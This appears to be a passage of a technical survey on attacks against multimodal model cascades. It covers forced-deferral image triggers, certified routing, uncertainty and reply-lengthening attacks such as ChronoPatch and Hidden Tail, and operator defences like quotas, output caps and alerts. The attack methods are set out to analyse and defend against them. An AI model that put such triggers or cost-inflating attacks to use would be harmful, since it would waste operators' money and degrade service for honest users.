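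In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend certificates to generated text by sorting replies into classes, such as harmful and harmless. They also calculate that smoothing can work with a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples with little loss. A routing decision already has only two classes, so the method should in principle fit a cascade. However, the researchers tested it against attacks that try to get past a model's safeguards, so whether it works for routing remains an open question.

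### Borders and patches

A certificate for small changes doesn't cover the border trigger. The default frame sets 82,944 colour values. If each differs from the original by half the brightness range, the change has a length of √82,944 × 0.5 = 144. An R of 1.16 would allow each value to change by only about 1/255 of the brightness range. Raising R to 144 with p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation 62 times the full brightness range, which would destroy the picture. Shrinking the picture to fit inside the frame also changes most of the remaining pixels.

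Certificates that cover only a limited change to each pixel have the same problem. If the limit is 8 brightness levels, the guarantee doesn't cover an image with even one pixel changed by 100 levels, and the frame may contain thousands of such pixels.

A guarantee against patches instead assumes that the attacker can change only one part of the image, but can change it in any way. One way to get this guarantee is to divide the image into nine equal tiles, run the weak model on each tile separately and take a majority vote of the nine results on whether to defer. A patch smaller than a tile can overlap at most four tiles. If all nine votes are to keep the query, the patch can reverse at most four of them, so the query is still kept by at least five votes to four.

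A border touches eight of the nine tiles, so this guarantee fails against it. The vote would also be inaccurate, because a ninth of a bar chart is rarely enough to tell which year was best, and its nine runs of the weak model would cost nearly as much as one call to the strong model.

If the operator knows the border's maximum width, a simpler guarantee is possible by cropping the border and computing the score only from the interior. The border's pixels then don't affect the score, so Δ is zero for every pattern the attacker could put there. However, this covers only attackers who don't alter the interior, and it has the drawbacks of cropping described earlier, such as lost chart labels. Liu and colleagues describe designing confidence estimates that stay reliable on altered images as an unresolved problem.

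### Two ways to guarantee the answer

Fixed routing protects the budget but not necessarily the answer, because an attacker may still trick the weak model into a confident error. The cascade is certain to return the right answer if either of these conditions holds for every permitted change:

- Fixed routing: the query always goes to the same model, and that model always answers correctly.
- Agreement: both models always answer correctly, so it doesn't matter which one the cascade uses.

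Agreement between the models stops an attacker from changing the answer, but not from raising the operator's costs. Suppose both models answer "C" to the bar chart question whatever the attacker does to the image. An attacker who forces a deferral still gets "C", but the operator pays 11 instead of 1. A user who wants a better answer gains nothing from this, but someone who only wants to waste the operator's money still can.

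Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, built an image classifier called ACES that can meet the fixed-routing condition. It develops a design by Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, that pairs a certified network with a more accurate one that has no certificate. ACES runs the certified network on noisy copies of the image and then proceeds as follows:

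1. If the vote shows that the network's entropy is reliably low, the certified network answers. The guarantee covers changes up to the smaller of two limits, one for the choice of network and one for the answer.
2. If the entropy is reliably high, the accurate network answers without a guarantee.
3. If the vote is too close to certify either choice, ACES returns an answer only if both networks agree on it.

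On ImageNet, the accurate network alone got 83.4% of images right and the smoothed network alone 57.2%. With a strict entropy limit, ACES got 80.0% right. The smoothed network reliably kept 45.0% of the images, and 31.8% of all images were certain to stay with it under any change of length up to 1.0. An attacker restricted to such changes could therefore raise the share that the network doesn't reliably keep from 55.0% to at most 68.2%. ACES guaranteed a correct answer under the same changes for 28.2% of the images.

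These results show that a system can certify its routing, but ACES doesn't save compute. Horváth and colleagues point out that smoothing takes so much compute that using a much larger accurate network adds a negligible amount. But in a multimodal cascade, the weak model is supposed to need much less compute than the strong one.

### Why separate certificates are not enough

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade can be unsafe even if each model's certificates are sound. In the cascades they studied, deferral depends on certificates instead of confidence scores. The first model with a certificate for the input gives the answer, and the cascade adopts that model's certificate as its own.

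Their proof needs only two models and two nearby inputs. For example, inputs could be positions on a line, with certificates that cover changes of up to 1. The first model answers A below position 0 and B from 0 upwards. The second model always answers A, so it has a certificate at every position.

- At position 0.5, the first model answers B but has no certificate, because its answer changes at 0. The cascade passes the input to the second model and returns A with a certificate.
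- At position 1.2, the first model answers B everywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, so it has a certificate. The cascade returns B.

The two positions are only 0.7 apart, but the cascade's answer changes from A to B, so its certificate at 0.5 is false even though both models' own certificates are true. The second model's certificate covers its answer but not which model answers. Similarly, a proof that the strong model always reads a chart correctly would not protect the user if altering the chart could keep it with the weak model.

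Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap. It searches for a nearby image on which no earlier model can certify its answer but a later model certifies a different one. On one cascade for handwritten digits, 96% of test images were correctly classified and certified as safe. The attack found counterexamples for 89% of those images, so only 11% of the test set was both correctly classified and resistant to the attack.

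On small colour photographs, the attack broke between 3% and 18% of the certificates. Mangal and colleagues write that cascades under attack almost always scored below the certified accuracy of the best single model. Their table shows this for only seven of 15 cascades, all on handwritten digits. The proof does not depend on how often the attack succeeds.

The proposed alternative is a weighted vote with a sound certificate. The vote is safe if the winner's certified votes outweigh all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other answer. With two equally weighted models, both must have certificates and agree, which is the agreement condition again. With unequal weights, the heavier model always wins and the other is redundant. Either way, both models run on every query, so the cascade's saving is lost.

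### Training the deferral rule

An operator can also train the deferral rule to resist attacks, though this does not give a proof for each query. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2025) does this for systems that pass each input to one of several fixed models or experts. A separately trained network makes that choice using only the input, so it is a router in the sense used here.

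They tested attacks that send an input to any unsuitable expert and targeted attacks that send it to a particular one. A targeted attack could profit an expert who is paid per query, for example. Their defence, SARD, adds a penalty to the router's training:

loss = ordinary routing loss + ν × largest shift in the router's score gaps

The penalty considers all permitted changes to the input, and ν sets its weight. SARD thus trains the router to keep the gaps between its scores steady, which should make the routing harder to reverse. The results compare SARD with earlier training methods:

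| Task | Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Worst targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | Earlier method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, error | Earlier method | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| House prices, error | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Object detection, precision | Earlier method | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| Object detection, precision | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

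SARD prevented most of the damage but lowered clean accuracy by nearly six points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The untargeted attack still lowered SARD's accuracy on that dataset by 17 points. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising an idealised version of their training loss leads towards the best possible robust routing. This guarantee applies to the training method and doesn't certify the routing of any individual input.

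The setting that Montreuil and colleagues study is much easier to defend than a multimodal cascade. They assume that the attack affects only the router and leaves the experts' predictions unchanged, and they simulated the experts for CIFAR-100. The forced deferral frame, by contrast, changes the weak model's reply, its score and the image that the strong model receives. Montreuil and colleagues report accuracy and error but not how many queries moved to each expert, so their results don't show how much SARD would save an operator. The trained networks were small classifiers and detectors. To steady a cascade's confidence score in the same way, an operator would have to train the weak language model or add a separate, robust deferral network.

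### Training the confidence score

Adversarial training usually aims to stop attacks from changing a model's answer. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined whether it also makes the model's confidence harder to manipulate. They attacked 23 existing adversarially trained image classifiers, using 8,000 images from each of two collections. One attack lowered the entropy of the predicted probabilities as far as possible and another raised it, with each pixel changed by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels. The gap between the two results shows how far an attacker can move the model's uncertainty.

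On CIFAR-10, the average gap was between 0.34 and 0.92, excluding one model that the attacks could not test reliably. The maximum entropy for ten categories is 2.30, so an attacker could move the entropy across 15 to 40% of its full range. On ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91, the average gap was between 1.35 and 2.27, or 20 to 33% of the range. These percentages assume natural logarithms.

An attacker who wants deferrals uses only the upward part of this range. But individual images can differ widely from the average. On several CIFAR-10 models, the attack left some images with an entropy near 0.1 and raised others to around 1.6. A cascade could defer many of the high-entropy images even if the average shift was modest.

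Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect some protection. With two possible answers, entropy is highest where the answer is about to change, so training that keeps the answer stable also limits how uncertain an attacker can make the model. But a cascade can defer to the expensive model well before that point, while the answer is unchanged. The proof also assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attacker and defender.

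The theory also predicts that adversarial training makes a model underconfident. If the true probability of an answer is z and the attacker can shift the model's prediction by β, the trained model should predict

α = z − β × (2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the value is 0.82. Most of the 23 models were underconfident on clean images. A cascade can adjust for a uniform shift by recalibrating its threshold.

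Protection against false confidence was uneven. Ledda and colleagues gave six of the models photographs from unfamiliar but similar categories and lowered the models' uncertainty about them. AUROC, here a measure of how well uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar images, fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five models. For the sixth, it fell to 0.35, worse than chance. In a cascade, such false confidence would keep queries that the weak model answers wrongly from reaching the strong model.

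The comparison doesn't include an ordinary model under the same attacks, so it doesn't measure how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training. Ledda and colleagues leave generative models to future work.

### Whether the strong model can cope with the altered image

Once a cascade defers, the answer depends on how well the strong model handles the altered image. Letting that model reason for longer may not make it much more robust. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results for OpenAI's o1-v, in which altered images fooled the model 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

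McDonald and colleagues repeated the test on other vision-language models, using 200 images that an earlier study had altered to mislead commercial chatbots. Each model identified the main object, either directly or after writing out its reasoning:

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
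| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models had to choose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so the two groups can be compared only on their gains. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps mainly if training has already made the model robust. The LLaVA results are weak evidence for this, because the gain was 13 altered images without adversarial training and 19 with light training. The two largest models fit the claim better, with gains of only one and ten images. InternVL 3.5, a newer reasoning model, also fits it better, because it benefited significantly from thousands of extra tokens only after adversarial training of its image encoder.

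Adversarial training improved accuracy on altered images more than reasoning did. Extensive training raised the accuracy of LLaVA's direct answers from 38% to 62%, while reasoning without such training reached only 44.5%. But on clean images, the model with reasoning and no adversarial training was 9.5 points more accurate than the extensively trained one.

A stronger attack had similar results. With full access to the models, McDonald and colleagues altered images until a model gave a wrong answer of their choice about an object's shape, colour or texture. In some tests, the prompt also contained a correct description of the object, repeated up to five times, and an instruction to trust the description over the image. Adding the instruction and five copies of the description raised the average number of attack steps needed from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6 to 7 for the model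 without adversarial training. The extra text slowed the attack on Delta2-LLaVA but did not prevent it.

These attacks were designed to cause wrong answers, whereas the forced deferral frame leaves the strong model's answers mostly intact. A more robust strong model would protect a user whose image someone else has altered. It would also benefit a user who forces a deferral to get a better answer, and longer reasoning would make that deferral more expensive. The comparison above limited each reply to 5 tokens without reasoning and 500 with it.

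To protect routing, the operator would have to make the weak model's confidence robust. The method behind FARE-LLaVA is a possible starting point because it retrains only the image encoder. But that training covered changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel, far smaller than those a frame can make. McDonald and colleagues also measured only answers and attack difficulty, not confidence scores.

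## Who pays for forced deferrals, and how spending can be limited

No practical method yet guarantees that a cascade's routing will withstand attack, so an operator has to expect some forced deferrals to succeed. The operator, the attacker or honest users may bear the cost, depending on the operator's budget, prices and limits.

### The operator's loss

At the earlier prices of 1 and 10 and a deferral rate of 30%, the average query costs 4, and a query with a working trigger costs 11. If a share *a* of the traffic carries the trigger, the average cost is

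4 + 7a

Each attacked query adds 7 to the cost on average rather than 10, because three in ten would have gone to the strong model anyway. If every query carries the trigger, the average cost per query is 11, which is more than the 10 it would cost to use the strong model alone. If a tenth of queries carry it, the average is 4.7, up 17.5% from 4 without an attack. The cascade stays cheaper than the strong model alone until attacked queries make up about 86% of the traffic.

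An attack raises the average cost by a larger percentage when the cascade normally defers fewer queries. At a deferral rate of 10%, the average cost is 2, and an attack on a tenth of the traffic raises it by 45%, to 2.9. An attacker who only wants to waste money can choose easy questions that the cascade would almost never have deferred, which adds nearly 10 to the cost of each query.

### Honest users under a fixed budget

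An operator who can't spend more may lower the threshold until total deferrals are back at 30%, which leaves fewer strong-model calls for honest users. The trigger frame pushes scores so low that most queries carrying it stay below the new threshold too. If 100 of 1,000 queries carry it and all of them are still deferred, they take 100 of the 300 available strong-model calls. The other 200 go to the 900 honest queries, whose deferral rate falls from 30% to 22%. If attackers sent 30% of the traffic and all of it were deferred, honest users would get no strong-model calls.

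In this example, 70 honest queries go to the weak model instead of the strong one. If the strong model would have answered 80% of them correctly and the weak model answers only 50%, honest users lose 21 correct answers. The attackers gain 70 strong-model calls, but on easier questions. The strong model might get 90% of those right and the weak model 85%, a gain of only three or four correct answers. Accuracy falls by less than two points over all 1,000 queries, but by nearly eight points on the 270 honest queries that used to get the strong model.

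An operator who watches only the average could easily miss this. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an extreme example of the same problem without an attacker. A cheap model is right on 99% of all traffic, so it meets a target of 99% average quality, but it fails every question about medication interactions. The paper proposes a separate minimum quality for each group of users or tasks, which requires the operator to define the groups and measure quality in each.

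Worse answers can also cost the operator money later. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a provider and a user who can ask again or give up when an answer is wrong. The provider pays for another model call if the user asks again, and incurs a penalty if the user gives up, because the user may cancel the subscription. The formula above includes neither cost.

### Flat fees, prices per query and prices by model

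Under a flat subscription, a user pays nothing extra for a strong-model call and, as Mahmood points out, gives up only the time spent waiting. The net value of an attempt is then the chance of a right answer times the value of that answer, minus the delay. Suppose a right answer saves the user five minutes. If the strong model raises the chance of getting one from 85% to 90%, forcing the deferral is worth 15 seconds of extra waiting. If it raises the chance from 40% to 90%, forcing the deferral is worth two and a half minutes.

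An operator could discourage forced deferrals by slowing the strong model, but honest users with hard questions would wait just as long as attackers. Mahmood finds that providers can profit from slowing their models when dissatisfied users are unlikely to cancel, but this makes the service worse for users.

If the operator charges a fixed price per query, the attacker can save money as well as get better answers. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. If the service charges X per query and direct access to the strong model costs Y, the attacker saves Y − X on every query. Suppose X is 5, Y is 12, and each forced deferral costs the operator 11. The attacker then saves 7 per query, and the operator loses 6. If the operator earns an average of 1 per query without an attack, its profit disappears once a seventh of the traffic carries the trigger.

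The attacker also has to recover the cost of making the trigger. Liu and colleagues call the cost per query negligible, but training the frame for Qwen's weak model took 19,200 framed images. If each image costs the attacker as much as three weak-model queries, training costs as much as 57,600 weak-model queries, and the attacker must ask about 8,200 queries to recover that. At 20 queries a day, this would take more than a year. Someone who downloads a frame that someone else trained saves money from the first query, as long as the frame works on the operator's weak model and the strong model can still answer.

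Charging by the model used removes the arbitrage. If the operator charges 25% above its costs, a deferred query costs the user 13.75, so it is cheaper to buy the strong model directly for 12. The operator no longer loses money on forced deferrals and may profit from them, so it has less incentive to prevent them. But when a stranger has altered the image, the honest customer pays 13.75 instead of 1.25. Security researchers call an attack that runs up someone else's bill a denial of wallet.

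The loss can also fall on a business between the router's operator and the end users. Shafran and colleagues consider a victim application that gets its answers through a router and charges its own users a fixed price. Charging by model protects the router's operator, but the application still pays the higher bill.

### Deferrals with longer replies

The price of a strong-model call depends on how much the model writes. In Elbakoury and colleagues' illustrative price list, a large model costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A query with 600 input and 400 output tokens costs 1.5 cents, of which 1.2 cents is for output. An image that doubles the length of the reply therefore raises the cost of the call by 80%.

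*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that lengthens replies by altering up to 5% of an image's area. The attacker sees only the finished replies. The attack starts with 100 random sets of patches, repeatedly varies those that produce the longest replies, then makes the best patches less conspicuous. Replies became 183% longer for Qwen3-VL-2B and 110% longer for Qwen3-VL-32B, the two models in Liu and colleagues' Qwen cascade. On three commercial services, with at most 500 queries each, replies became 82% longer for ChatGPT-5, 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

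The table combines the Qwen figures with the usual prices, assuming that output makes up 80% of the cost of each model's normal reply:

| Attack | Weak-model run | Strong-model call | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Longer replies | 2.5 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| Forced deferral | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Both | 2.5 | 18.8 | 21.3 |

Longer replies alone double the cost, and forced deferral alone multiplies it by 2.75. Together they multiply it by 5.3, close to the product of the two factors.

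Nobody appears to have tested an image that both forces deferral and lengthens the strong model's reply. Liu and colleagues capped replies at 64 tokens, which left little room for longer ones. An attacker could keep the border trigger fixed, so that nearly every query reaches the strong model, and then search for patches that lengthen its replies. On Qwen3-VL-32B, Xing and colleagues needed an average of 1,093 queries per image to reach the limit of 1,024 tokens. At 5 per query, a search of that length would cost the attacker about 5,500, while the finished image adds only about 10 to the operator's cost each time someone uses it. Under a flat fee, the attacker pays nothing extra, and the search alone would cost the operator at least 12,000.

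A reusable pattern would avoid most of this expense. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues describe a single patch for models that process video, which was trained once and made replies more than 205 times as long.

Honest users can also trigger such an attack without knowing it. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who posts altered pictures online, where other people find them and ask a model about them. The model answers normally, then keeps producing special tokens that the interface doesn't display. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average output grew from 80 to 1,543 tokens, of which users saw 160. The wait grew from 3 to 49 seconds, but the visible answers scored as well as before. The test used only ten photographs and gave the attacker full access to the model. If a strong model reacted the same way, a call would cost about 156 instead of 10.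 A service that bills by output token could charge the user for tokens that were never displayed.

A cap on output length limits this loss without having to identify the altered image. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested caps of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on a model whose normal replies averaged 68. On one set of photographs, the attacked replies always reached the cap, so they were about 4 to 30 times the normal length, depending on the cap.

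A tight cap also cuts off useful answers. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested text models with different token budgets. Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 40.5% on ordinary questions with 120 tokens and 79.4% with about 4,000. An operator could set the cap by task, with a low one for reading a receipt and a high one for a physics problem.

Penalising repetition is a less reliable alternative. It didn't shorten the attacked replies in Fu and colleagues' tests. Xing and colleagues used a stronger penalty, which shortened attacked replies by 45% on one model and 66% on another, but it also changed 94 of 100 normal replies on the first model and 51 of 100 on the second.

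### Which limits have been tested

Spending limits add little cost because they only require counting, but checks that need another model can be expensive. In a worked example by Elbakoury and colleagues, a text cascade of three models costs 9.8 times less than sending every query to the largest model, but only 1.9 times less if a mid-sized model has to judge each answer.

Researchers have tested output caps, request limits and spending limits against attacks, but not on multimodal cascades. Five other measures remain proposals, with no published test against forced deferral. They are quotas on strong-model calls, thresholds for individual users, alerts on deferral rates, charges for deferrals, and routing based on trusted data.

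*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for spending limits, in a study of text agents that call outside tools. In the attack it describes, a compromised tool returns padded results, which the agent keeps and is billed for again at every later step. Limits on prompt size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending stopped all 41 recorded attacks when the researchers replayed them. In a separate live test, the limits blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 normal tasks finish. Such limits seem rare in practice. Only one of the 95 public code repositories for agent tools that the researchers audited limited cost.

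Those attacks were easy to distinguish from normal use by cost. The most expensive normal session cost $0.025, while most attacked sessions whose cost the researchers could calculate exceeded $0.10. In a cascade, a forced deferral costs 11, the same as a normal one, so a spending limit has to count deferrals over time. An attacker can also use up a budget and leave later tasks unfinished, which turns a cost attack into a loss of service.

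### A quota for each account

Suppose every user sends 100 queries a day and the operator allows each account 40 strong-model calls. Once an account has used them, the weak model answers the rest. An ordinary user needs about 30 calls, but an honest user who works with barely legible scans needs 80. An attacker puts the trigger on all 100 queries, using either one account or three.

| User | Strong-model calls sought | Calls allowed | Queries left with the weak model against the user's wishes |
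|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Honest user with hard questions | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Attacker with one account | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Attacker with three accounts | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The quota cuts the cost of the attacker's single account from 1,100 to 500 a day. But an attacker with three accounts avoids the quota completely, because each account needs to make only 33 or 34 calls. The quota also leaves the honest user with the weak model's answers to 40 hard questions a day. If the weak model has a 40% chance of answering each one correctly and the strong model has a 90% chance, that user loses 20 right answers a day on average.

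Raising the quota from 40 calls to 80 helps this user but also raises the maximum an account can cost the operator from 500 a day to 900. If the account's owner pays at least that maximum, the operator can't lose money however many accounts an attacker opens. If accounts are free, the quota doesn't limit the total loss. The operator could instead charge for calls above the quota. The honest user could then buy the other 40, but anyone who unknowingly uploads an altered image would pay too.

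Shafran and colleagues suggest a variant that gives each user a separate threshold, adjusted to keep a steady share of that user's queries going to the strong model. An attacker held to 30% can't get more calls but can still choose which queries get them by adding the trigger only to the most important ones. The honest user with 80 hard questions would get 30 calls. The method also needs some history for each user, and Shafran and colleagues concede that an attacker could avoid it by creating a new account for every query.

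Any quota should count computation instead of requests. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked text models with prompts that cause extremely long replies. On their own server with 16 accelerator chips, as few as five such requests a minute could severely degrade the service, and in the worst cases throughput fell to 1% of normal. They report that commercial services typically allow ten requests a minute. In the quota example, 40 normal strong-model calls use 400 units of computation. If longer replies raise this to 18.8 units per call, a limit of 400 would stop an account after 21 calls.

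### Alerts on unusual deferral rates

Elbakoury and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of traffic that goes to each model, because unnecessary use of an expensive model doesn't show up in measures of quality. In the running example, an attack on a tenth of the traffic raises the deferral rate from 30% to 37%. Over 1,000 queries, that is 70 more deferrals, while chance usually accounts for a difference of only about 15. An attack on 1% of the traffic raises the rate to 30.7%, and it takes about 39,000 queries to distinguish that from chance. By then the rate may have changed for ordinary reasons, such as a new product feature that brings harder questions. Unusually low rates should also trigger an alert, since an attack that makes the cascade keep wrong answers reduces deferrals.

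Monitoring individual accounts reveals a careless attacker much sooner. If 30% of an ordinary user's queries are hard and they come in random order, the chance that ten in a row go to the strong model is about six in a million. For an honest user with 80% hard queries, the chance is about one in nine. An alert on ten deferrals in a row would regularly flag this second user, so it justifies reviewing an account but not blocking it. An attacker who uses each account only once would not trigger the alert.

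### Routing by trusted account and task data

An operator can also base part of the decision on information the attacker doesn't control. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend using the customer's account tier and the task type declared by the application's code instead of letting untrusted text influence the routing rules. For example, an expense application could label its requests as receipt scanning, and the operator could defer at most 5% of them. Even if every receipt carried a trigger, the average cost would be at most 1.5. Honest users with unreadable receipts would still compete with attackers for the few strong-model calls.

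An operator who replaces the confidence score with trusted data loses most of the savings. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate the effect of using a router that can't tell one request from another. If the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one is right 99% of the time, and the operator wants 98% accuracy overall, then 89% of requests have to go to the expensive model. Even if the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, the total bill falls by only about a tenth. It makes more sense to use trusted data to set a maximum deferral rate and use the confidence score to choose which queries to defer within that limit.

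Account data helps less when the image comes from someone other than the account holder. A product review with an altered photograph reaches the system through an honest customer's account, with a legitimate task label, and uses up that customer's quota. Limiting the deferrals any one reviewer can cause would work better here, though a reviewer could evade the limit by posting under several names.
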